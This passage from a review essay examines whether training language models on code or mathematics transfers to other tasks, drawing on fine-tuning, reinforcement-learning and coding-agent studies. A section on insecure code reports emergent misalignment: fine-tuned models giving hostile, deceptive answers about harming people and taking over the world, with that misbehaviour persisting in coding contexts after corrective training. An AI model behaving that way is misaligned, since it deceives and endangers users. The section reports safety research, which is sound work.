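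The three controlled studies provide evidence of some transfer from code to mathematics, structured output and certain kinds of reasoning, along with a loss of knowledge that depends on how and when the code is introduced. They don't show a general rise in ability. Their largest model has 2.8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and none of them shows what happens to these effects after the long post-training that commercial models now receive.

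### Which features of code help

Developers can train a pretrained model on code through supervised fine-tuning, which takes little enough compute to repeat thousands of times. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, used this method in 3,331 experiments on models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They built one set of 120,000 instructions with answers in code, spread over ten programming languages, and another of the same size in ordinary language. They tested each model after fine-tuning on the code, the ordinary language or an even mix of the two, and without fine-tuning.

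Across 14 starting models, training on code or on a mix that included code gave the best result on 86% of the tests of mathematics and code understanding, and on 64% of the tests of ordinary language and general knowledge. Two of the four training options included code, so picking a winner at random would give 50%. The advantage is clear on the first group of tests but small on the second.

In the more original part of the work, the researchers damaged the code on purpose and measured the effect on the models. Some changes removed clues to meaning by renaming every variable to something like `var_1`, replacing keywords with nonsense such as "garply", or swapping the comments for ones from unrelated programs. Others disturbed the layout and structure, for instance by deleting all the spaces. Nearly every change made the models perform worse, and disturbing the structure did more harm than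 removing clues to meaning, especially in mathematics and coding.

Waheed and colleagues also had a model rewrite the programs in other forms. Pseudocode and flowcharts, which show the order of steps and the branches without the exact syntax, often worked as well as real code on tests that didn't involve writing programs. The same procedure written as a numbered list of English sentences generally did worst. The good results for pseudocode and flowcharts are in some tension with the researchers' view that structural changes, among which they count these two forms, should do the most harm. Both findings would fit if models benefit from seeing loops and conditions laid out explicitly, and the programming language may matter much less.

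Models trained on code with absurd or misleading comments, or in an invented language, often did about as well as models trained on more readable versions. Waheed and colleagues suggest that models exploit regular surface patterns that remain after these changes. If so, part of the benefit of training on code may have little to do with learning to reason step by step.

The programming language made only a small difference. Python often gave the best results on ordinary-language tests, perhaps because it reads most like English, while Java and Rust often ranked near the top for mathematics.

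### Six models trained on Python alone

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Code Helps Different Tasks?*, fine-tuned six chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on 1,706 Python problems with working solutions. Any law, medicine or finance in these examples was incidental. The researchers then tested the models on five sets of questions (two of school-style multiple choice, and one each on law, financial reports and medical calculations), three sets of mathematics problems and three of programming problems. The scores are averages of three runs.

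| Model | Question answering, before → after | Mathematics and code, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.3 → 46.2 | 66.2 → 68.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 43.1 → 45.4 | 65.4 → 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.8 → 45.4 | 57.1 → 57.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.5 → 46.7 | 60.4 → 59.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.2 → 37.7 | 52.1 → 50.7 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 36.2 → 36.9 | 38.0 → 38.6 |

The average question-answering score rose for all six models, by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points, even though question answering was the area furthest from the training data. Mathematics scores rose for four models, one of them by only 0.1 points, and programming scores rose for three. Qwen3 lost 6.5 points on programming after training only on correct programs, perhaps because it already wrote better code than the training examples.

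Yu and colleagues repeated the training with ten kinds of program, such as sorting, string handling and dynamic programming (solving a problem by combining solutions to smaller ones). All 60 resulting models had higher average scores on question answering. No kind of program was best everywhere. On medium-difficulty mathematics problems, simple utility programs raised Llama 3.1's score by 7.6 points and dynamic programming lowered it by 2.9, but dynamic programming did better than utility programs on Llama 3.2. The test has 105 questions, so 7.6 points is about eight questions.

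The gains are hard to interpret because Yu and colleagues ran no significance tests and had no comparison models trained on an equal amount of ordinary text. Without that comparison, any brief extra training might have had the same effect as the code.

The improvement in question answering depends heavily on the two school-style sets, ARC-Challenge and ScienceQA. In a closer check of one run, removing them cut the average gain from 1.65 points to 0.81. Without them, 45 of the 60 models still improved, but none of the ten Qwen1.5 models did.

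The researchers had guessed that simple utility programs, which turn written rules into conditions, teach a model to apply the rules stated in a question. To test this, they sorted a sample of ARC questions by type. Utility programs helped more than other kinds of code by 0.28 points on questions about applying a rule and by 2.89 points on questions of plain fact. Python exercises are unlikely to teach facts about coal or minerals, so the training may have changed how the models choose between answer options more than what they know or how they reason. The sample was small and a single AI annotator sorted it, so this is only weak evidence.

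Some of the gains in mathematics came from the test conditions. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the main tests cut each answer off at 256 tokens. The fine-tuned models wrote shorter answers on average, which may have helped them finish within the limit. A later set of runs used more training data and allowed 1,024 tokens. Qwen2.5 without fine-tuning then scored 91.1%, up from 76.3%, and the number of fine-tuned models that beat the model they started from fell from 16 of 30 to 6. Llama 3.1 kept its gains at both limits, so the cut-off doesn't explain all the gains.

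The fine-tuning evidence therefore supports a small, fairly regular benefit outside programming, but it doesn't establish that code causes it. All of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on code may affect other tasks differently.

### Insecure code and behaviour far from code

Training a model on code can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks, as Betley and colleagues found by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling users about the flaws. The model began giving hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming, including statements about harming people and taking over the world. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

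The researchers also ran controls that many studies of code's benefits lack. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Insecure code alone was evidently not enough to cause the effect, and its apparent purpose mattered.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found the effect real but less common than the first reports suggested. Betley and colleagues' original rate of about 20% came from eight questions they picked for their interesting answers, and the rate was 6% on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, counting a model as affected only if it behaved worse than a copy trained on secure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 and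 Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect consistently, and three other models showed it in one of two runs. Larger models were more susceptible overall (correlation 0.67).

On average, a model had learned 93% of the narrow coding task before its other answers began to change, so stopping training early usually avoided the misbehaviour.

Researchers disagree about why bad behaviour learned from code spreads to other tasks. One explanation is that the models acquire something like a general villainous character. *Follow the Gradient* describes work by Wang and colleagues in which different kinds of harmful fine-tuning led to a similar internal pattern. On their account, behaving badly in general is a more stable solution for the model than behaving badly only in code.

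Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread of harmful behaviour is ordinary generalisation and largely predictable. They took six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters and, before any harmful training, measured how close each of 822 test prompts lay to the planned training data in the model's internal representation. After the training, the closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer prompts always drew more harmful answers. Before the harmful training, it was close to zero. They averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20, which smooths out noise, so prediction for a single prompt would be weaker.

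The form of the data mattered as much as its subject. Li and colleagues kept the content of the harmful examples but changed the format, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code that returned the same advice, and this cut the effect by about half on average. The supposedly general pattern also did not hold across formats. The internal directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

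These results suggest that training on one task affects other tasks that the model represents as similar, which may not be the ones people would group under the same subject. For example, a model can represent a question about donating blood and a question about a pension as similar because both ask for advice. On this evidence, training can affect tasks well outside its subject, but its reach is still limited.

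Misbehaviour learned from insecure code can also persist in coding contexts after further training meant to remove it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code and then on harmless, helpful examples. The model's answers improved in ordinary tests, but it still misbehaved when the prompt set up a coding context, even after training on the full set of about 43,000 harmless examples. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern.

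Emergent misalignment, though, changes how a model behaves rather than what it can do. GPT-4o could already write hostile replies, and the fine-tuning made them more likely. Teaching a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before is presumably harder, which fits the modest gains from Python exercises. Model size may also matter. The fine-tuning studies of possible benefits used models of at most 9 billion parameters, and in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests insecure code had no consistent effect on models that small. If useful skills also spread more widely in larger models, the small-model experiments understate what training on code does for the systems people use. No one has yet published a controlled experiment of this kind on a full-scale model.

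## How reinforcement learning carries skill from one domain to another

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, whereas in the fine-tuning experiments on code, models learned to imitate answers from other sources. Attempts are easiest to score in mathematics and programming, so most published experiments train only on those two subjects. If practice on equations also makes a model better at reading contracts, companies' spending on two subjects improves models in many. If not, every field needs its own problems and its own way of checking answers, as the middle form of the claim predicts.

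### One training step

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a set of questions and a program that checks whether answers are correct. In each training step, the model writes several answers to each question in a batch, and the program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the passing answers more probable and the failing ones less probable. The next step starts from the adjusted model.

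In a widely used method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the size of the push depends on how the other answers to the same question did:

push = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose 4 of 16 answers pass. Then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each passing answer gets a push of +1.73 and each failing answer a push of −0.58. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every push is zero, so the model learns only from questions it gets right some of the time.

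The method of checking answers depends on the subject. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 problems with three kinds of check. For mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For code, a program runs the model's code on test cases and gives the reward only if every test passes. Science answers vary too much in wording for exact matching, so a small language model judges whether the answer agrees with the reference. All three methods check only the result, so a faulty derivation that reaches the right number earns the full reward.

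Many requests have no reference answer. A request for cheap places to stay in Hong Kong, for example, could have many good replies. For requests like this, developers use a reward model, which scores the whole reply.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Most problems allow more than one approach. To find the two closest numbers in a list, a program can compare every pair or sort the list first and compare neighbours. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, treat an answer as the result of two stages. Given a prompt x, the model first picks a strategy z and then writes an answer y that follows it. The probability of the whole answer is

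π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

Training can make the model better at carrying out a strategy or make it choose that strategy more often. The paper's theory of transfer is mainly about the second effect.

The researchers had found signs of such a shift in Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after 200 training steps on mathematics problems, and used another language model to sort the answers by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, eight of the 16 answers before training searched a sorted list, six compared every pair and two used a third method. After training, all 16 searched a sorted list.

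After training, about one in eight answers used a strategy missing from the 16 original answers to the same question. These strategies were not necessarily new, because a strategy that a model picks 5% of the time will be missing from a sample of 16 answers about 44% of the time.

The formula for transfer starts from how much more often the model picks each strategy on the training prompts x₁, x₂ and so on. For a new prompt x′, it gives

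π_after(z | x′) ∝ π_before(z | x′) × ∏ᵢ [π_after(z | xᵢ) / π_before(z | xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ)

The ratio in square brackets is the factor by which strategy z became more common on training prompt xᵢ. The exponent c is the overlap between the new prompt and that training prompt. It is calculated from their features, the lists of numbers φ(x) that stand for each prompt inside the model:

c(x′, xᵢ) = φ(x′)·φ(xᵢ) / |φ(xᵢ)|²

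The overlap appears as an exponent because the theory makes each strategy's probability proportional to the exponential of its score, a weighted sum of the prompt's features. Training on a prompt changes the weights only along that prompt's own features. If a new prompt has an overlap of 0.5 with the trained one, the strategy's score changes half as much on the new prompt, so the exponential is multiplied by the square root of the factor for the trained prompt.

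An invented example has two strategies, A and B, and one training prompt. Training raises A from 50% to 90% on that prompt and lowers B from 50% to 10%, which multiplies A's share by 1.8 and B's by 0.2. A new prompt starts at 60% A and 40% B, and its overlap with the training prompt is 0.5.

- A: 0.6 × √1.8 ≈ 0.805
- B: 0.4 × √0.2 ≈ 0.179

Dividing each by their sum, 0.984, gives about 82% for A and 18% for B. If the model always carries out its chosen strategy correctly, its success rate rises from 60% to 82% on a task that only A can solve and falls from 40% to 18% on a task that only B can solve, although the overlap is the same in both cases. With an overlap of zero, neither success rate would change, and with an overlap of 1, the model would pick A about 93% of the time.

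So the more a new task resembles the training data, the more a habit spreads to it, whether or not the habit helps. The theory predicts that, with long enough training, the model keeps only the strategies with the most support from overlapping training prompts. If none of these works on the new task, the model loses an ability it had. Supervised fine-tuning should cause this loss more often than reinforcement learning, because it reinforces only the strategies used in the example answers, while reinforcement learning reinforces every strategy that passes the check.

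The proof assumes, among other things, a fixed list of strategies, features that don't change during training, and training prompts whose features have nothing in common. Real models meet none of these assumptions exactly. The experiments support only the direction of the theory's predictions, because they compare scores before and after training but don't estimate overlaps and use them to predict the scores. The idea fits the work on harmful fine-tuning, in which the prompts closest to the training data in the model's internal representation drew the most harmful answers.

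### Training in one domain and testing in others

Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters separately on six domains, using 3,000 problems from each, and tested every model on all six. The domains were mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, which mostly means predicting a program's output without running it. Training on any domain raised scores in mathematics, programming and science. Scores in logic, simulation and tables barely moved unless the model had trained on that domain. The pattern was much the same at both sizes.

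Cheng, Hao and colleagues attribute this to pretraining data, which they say already contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning brings that knowledge out, whereas a model has to learn logic puzzles more or less from scratch. This is plausible, but Qwen's pretraining data is not public, and the difficulty of the tests could explain part of the pattern. Within mathematics and programming, training in other domains raised scores on easy tests much more than on hard ones. It made almost no difference on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles on which the models scored very low to begin with.

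The difficulty of the training problems also affects how well skill carries over. When the team trained the 7-billion-parameter model mainly on harder mathematics problems instead of the full mixture, it scored 5.9 points higher on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, concluded that training on mathematics helps a model with puzzles and hurts its coding. After they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,000 mathematics problems, its average on two kinds of logic puzzle rose from 9.1% to 24.1%, and its average on two programming tests fell from 67.5% to 60.6%.

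Results on the individual tests are less consistent. HumanEval rose from 70.1% to 82.0%, while the other programming test, MBPP, fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. Most of the puzzle gain came from zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and owns which pet. The model scored 0.3% on these before reinforcement learning. The instruction-tuned version of the same model, which had already learned to answer requests, scored 31.5% without any reinforcement learning from Li's team. The original model's low score was therefore probably due more to not answering in the required form than to poor reasoning.

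The instruction-tuned version gives a cleaner test. After the same mathematics training, its score rose from 10.1% to 25.0% on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, but fell slightly on zebra puzzles. It also fell on both programming tests, from 82.9% to 78.1% and from 62.8% to 53.6%. This is decent evidence that mathematics training helps with logic puzzles and hurts programming, though the help with puzzles is narrower than the averages suggest.

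Training on code improved the instruction-tuned model on four of five tests of mathematics and puzzles, but made the other version worse on four of the five. Li, Pan and colleagues think this happened partly because, after training on code, the other version often answered non-code questions in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

Both teams used only tasks with checkable answers. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) included law, finance and medicine, and compared the scores of 18 open models on 16 benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning. On average, the training raised scores by 2.87 points in the domains it covered and lowered them by 3.19 points elsewhere, but results varied widely. Eight of the 18 models did worse even in the domains they were trained in. One model gained about 25 points inside its domain and 24 outside, while another gained 30 points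 inside and lost 23 outside.

The models differed in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the cause, so Hu and colleagues also trained three models of their own. Each started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained on 40,000 problems from mathematics, code or knowledge-heavy subjects. Training on mathematics also improved performance on code, but training on either one made the model worse at knowledge-heavy questions. The model trained on knowledge-heavy questions got better at mathematics and, oddly, worse at its own subject. As the mathematics training continued, the gap between gains inside and outside mathematics widened.

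The studies seem to disagree about whether practice in one domain helps others, and I think much of the disagreement comes from how the models were trained before reinforcement learning. Cheng, Hao and colleagues began with models that had only been pretrained. Such models often ramble, fail to finish or ignore the requested format. Almost any reinforcement learning reduces these faults, which raises scores in every subject the model already knows. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in Hu's experiments had already been trained on long worked answers from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, so it had less to gain from fixing such faults.

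Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Qwen3-14B had only been pretrained, while Gemma 3 12B had already been instruction-tuned.

| Test | Qwen, before → after | Gemma, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
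| Reading comprehension (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

After the same training, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on programming contests, planning and tool calls. Qwen's jump in reading comprehension more likely came from learning to answer the question and stop than from learning mathematics.

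A tendency to keep working is useful in a long derivation but harmful in a task that needs one precise action. For example, on a tool-use question requesting five facts about axolotls, Qwen made the one correct call before training and was marked right. After training, it made the same call, then invented further exchanges with the tool and repeated the call, and was marked wrong.

Developers can try to choose training subjects for their effect on others. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) found that transfer varies sharply with the training domain, and it describes a schedule that favours domains whose training changes the model's parameters in the same direction as training on the others. Skill with a tool may carry further than knowledge of a subject. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues trained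 a 7-billion-parameter model to use a Python interpreter on mathematics problems alone. It averaged 53.2% on three mostly scientific benchmarks, against 44.7% for an instruction-tuned model of the same size without tools. Giving the instruction-tuned model the tools lowered its average to 38.7%.

### Verifiers and reward models

Training on mathematics with a verifier differs from training on conversation with a reward model in both the prompts and the source of the reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately. Each run started from Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, and used the same training procedure on 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web in many subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from a verifier or from a reward model that was not given a reference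 answer.

The tests of conversation were AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares each reply with one from GPT-4. The score is roughly the share of comparisons the tested model wins, and the AlpacaEval 2 score is adjusted for reply length.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
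| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics and programming scores vary little across the trained models. On MATH500 and HumanEval, the model trained on chat with a reward model scored within a point of the one trained on mathematics, and on the harder AIME it scored 2.6 points lower. Conversation scores vary much more. Verifier training on mathematics prompts reached only 29.9 on AlpacaEval, and a separate model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, drawn from the web, reached only 30.3. The reward model helped little on mathematics prompts and helped more as the prompts became more open-ended.

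Some of the gain on code is not transfer, because about a quarter of the chat prompts concerned technology and computing. Only 4.4% concerned mathematics or statistics, so overlap in subject matter explains less of the gain on mathematics. Much of the gain probably has little to do with subject matter. With just 1,000 chat prompts, the model reached 76.4% on MATH500 and 83.5% on HumanEval, and more prompts did not raise the HumanEval score. When the model was instead trained on mathematics problems with a verifier, its HumanEval score fell from 58.5% to 7.3% after one pass through the problems, then reached 81.1% by the fifth. A model doesn't forget and relearn programming that fast, and Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format.

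They argue that the later gains reflect real reasoning, because reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while right answers in the wrong format were always rare. However, their count of reasoning errors includes answers that collapsed into repetition or only restated the problem, so learning to avoid those would also lower the count.

The gap in conversation holds up better. It persisted when a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, marked the replies, although the scores were much lower (21.9 for chat training against 8.9 for mathematics). It also persisted on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. The gap appeared in an 8-billion-parameter model too, and a smaller one appeared in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. But the reward model and the judges are substitutes for human taste, so these benchmarks can't confirm or rule out Wyeth's suspicion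 that companies train models to impress.

Companies can combine the two kinds of training. Yin and colleagues trained a model first on mathematics with the verifier, then on chat with the reward model. It scored 83.2% on MATH500, their highest for a model of this size, and 80.3 on Arena-Hard. Its AlpacaEval score was 48.8, below the 61.2 from chat training alone.

### New abilities or existing ones

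A model that solves a problem only after reinforcement learning may have learned something new, or it may already have been able to solve the problem but rarely did. Researchers test this by letting the model try each problem many times and measuring pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

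Yue and colleagues started the dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning ability with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They found that trained models did better than their base models when allowed a few attempts at each problem, but that the base models caught up or moved ahead when allowed many. They interpreted this as evidence that training helps a model find solutions it could already reach in fewer attempts.

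Later work supports this for familiar problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school word problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right after it. Given 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all 29. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes the same pattern for trivia questions. Training made facts easier to recall, and the gap between the trained and untrained models narrowed as the attempts rose to 256. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) cites a study by Karan and Du in which a better way of sampling from an untrained model approached or beat reinforcement learning on several reasoning benchmarks.

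Cheng, Huang and colleagues collected 1,024 answers per problem from Qwen3-14B before and after mathematics training and found results on both sides.

| Test | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@1024, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100 → 97.5 |
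| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |

Single-attempt scores rose on every test. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model fell behind on three tests and moved ahead on three.

Several of these Pass@1024 figures are weak evidence. GPQA questions are multiple choice, so a model that varies its guesses will pick the right answer to every question at least once in 1,024 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would solve about 64% of the problems. Each year's AIME set has only 30 questions, and the drop on AIME 2024 and the rise on AIME 2025 each come from two questions. The untrained model solved the two 2024 questions three times and once in 1,024 attempts, and the trained model never solved either. Neither year's change is statistically significant (p = 0.5 for both).

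The BoxNet result is more reliable. BoxNet tests whether a model can plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets. Training on mathematics raised the number of problems solved out of 100 from 34 to 51 for one model and from 16 to 30 for Gemma. On one problem, Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts before training and succeeded in 749 afterwards. Training can also sharply reduce performance on a problem. After training on mathematics and code together, Qwen failed all 1,024 attempts at a contest problem that it had previously solved 375 times, because every program it wrote was now too slow.

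Cheng, Huang and colleagues show that training can change which problems a model solves in practice by changing how often it picks each strategy, without adding or removing any strategies. Suppose only one strategy solves a problem, and the model picks it 0.3% of the time. In 1,024 attempts, the model has a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once. If training cuts the rate to 0.03%, the chance falls to about 26%. Raising the rate would have the opposite effect.

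The best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new strategies comes from an artificial setting where researchers knew everything the model had seen. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on a made-up language with rules for replacing strings with single letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a target letter. Each answer was limited to 256 tokens, which was too short for the ordinary one-rule-at-a-time solution to the harder problems.

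Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts. It had combined rules into shortcuts that never appeared in its training data, such as turning "bae" straight into "a". Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every step and found that most of the shortcuts were valid. They also tried training the model to imitate its own successful answers, a simpler method that improved faster at first but then stalled and produced many invalid shortcuts. Imitation copies any bad steps in a successful answer. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, compares successes with failures on the same question, so it makes steps that are more common in the failures less likely.

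The shortcuts emerged only if pretraining had shown the model long runs of consecutive replacements. A model that had seen equally many replacements in scattered places didn't develop the shortcuts. Reinforcement learning built them by combining parts the model had learned in pretraining.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They set four levels of difficulty beyond the length limit, with 40 circuits in each, and the starting model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at the four levels with 16 attempts. It also applied a kind of shortcut that its training had never required, correctly on seven circuits out of nine. The skill transferred only a short distance, since the new shortcut closely resembled the ones the model had practised. In both experiments the length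 limit put the problems out of reach, so the model learned shorter ways to do what it could in principle already do step by step.

Training conditions also matter. Cheng, Huang and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged training widened the range of problems a model could solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), ordinary training left the average Pass@256 slightly below the untrained model's, while training that introduced problems in a planned order raised it above. For models that use tools, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the trained model's lead over the untrained one widened with more attempts, whereas in mathematics it usually narrows.

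Part of the dispute is over the word "new". A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in the strictest sense training never makes an impossible answer possible. But a solution that appears once in a million attempts is of no practical use to a user. The evidence fits a view between the two camps. On familiar mathematics, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ability reliable. On problems where the model rarely succeeds, it can combine known pieces into procedures that the model had no practical chance of producing before. Both effects depend on what the model learned in pretraining, which favours the middle form of the claim, although a niche then includes whatever the model can build from the pieces it already knows.

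### From small models to frontier systems

The models in these experiments have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, except for the one trained on the made-up language, which is smaller. Yin and colleagues' runs took 20 to 27 GPU-hours each. Companies don't publish comparable details for their best systems, but those are much larger and are trained for far longer on a far wider range of tasks.

Evidence on how model size affects transfer is mixed. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model that Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained on all six domains fell behind the same model without that training after 64 attempts, while the 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead throughout. They suggest that a stronger starting model finds new lines of reasoning more easily. Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same families and found that gains inside the training domain grew faster with size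 than gains outside it. Both findings could be true, since a larger model might learn more from training but gain mostly in the domain it practised.

Some findings should carry over to larger models because they don't depend on size. A question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong gives GRPO no signal, and a habit that helps one task can still hurt another. The sizes of the gains and losses are much less likely to carry over, because much of the transfer in these studies comes from models learning to follow instructions and finish their answers, which frontier systems learned long ago. Frontier systems also train on many domains together, so fewer tasks are very different from anything they have practised. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that training on all six of their domains at once matched or beat training on any single one, with little sign of interference.

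Transfer is harder to forecast than progress in the training domain, even for a single model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computing used. The curves predicted later scores well in mathematics but much less reliably in programming and planning.

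## How coding agents perform on work that is not programming

In the training experiments, practice on code or mathematics usually changed a model's performance on other tasks modestly. Programming skill can also help with other work directly. Companies keep invoices, timetables and stock records in software, so an agent can do office work by writing programs that read and change them. The agents that solved Brainfuck problems by writing Python did something similar.

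### How a coding agent does office work

Developers often give a business agent a fixed set of tools. A banking agent might have one tool that reads a balance and another that transfers money, with the bank's rules built into each. A coding agent usually has only a command line and a text editor, and it writes whatever small programs the job needs.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to send a reminder to every customer whose payment is more than 30 days late. The agent first lists the tables in the accounts database and prints a few rows of each. It then plans the task, for example by deciding to leave out disputed invoices, and writes and runs a program to carry out the plan. If the program uses the column name `due_date` when the real name is `date_due`, the database returns an error that identifies the unknown column, and the agent corrects the name and tries again. But if the program counts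 the 30 days from the invoice date instead of the due date, it runs without an error and sends reminders to customers who are not yet 30 days late.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) tested models on a standardised exam in using Microsoft Office. With a single chance to write a program for each task, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 36.2% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 36.6%. As coding agents, which could run their programs and fix them, they reached 68.8% and 53.0%, compared with 95.5% for the reference solutions. The agents also had more tools, so running and fixing programs may not explain the whole gain. The agents' programs ran successfully 98–99% of the time, and many of the remaining mistakes were in details such as style names, colour values and chart layouts.

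### Twenty scenarios in a business system

Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, tested coding agents on a fictional company they built in Odoo, an open-source system that keeps a firm's sales, purchasing, stock, manufacturing and staff records together. The agents had a command line, the database login and short examples of five kinds of Odoo record, but no full documentation, so they had to explore the system themselves.

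In one scenario, a customer needed 40 office chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000, and another needed 30 within 10 days for at most $9,000. The agent had to keep a gross margin of at least 25%, spend as little as possible on supplies and leave list prices unchanged. It could use chairs in stock or have more made, and it had to enter the orders in Odoo. A program then compared the final database with the correct outcome and scored whether the agent had met the constraints, found the cheapest plan, linked related records and followed the company's policies.

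On ten easy scenarios, such as entering orders for one or two customers or picking the cheapest vendor, the agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80% on the checks, which doesn't mean it completed 80% of the jobs perfectly. To make the tasks difficult, the researchers had to require at least five decisions under at least five constraints, and many of those problems were also hard for people to solve without a computer.

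Across 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty, the agent performed worse as constraints accumulated. Its plans at medium difficulty were workable but cost more than necessary, and on the hardest scenarios it stopped meeting the constraints. GPT-5 produced business plans as good as Claude's or better, but it made more faulty calls to Odoo and scored lower overall. Part of the difference between the two models therefore came from programming, even in office work. Twenty scenarios are too few to measure success rates precisely, so the study is more useful for the kinds of mistake it describes.

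### Mistakes that produce no error

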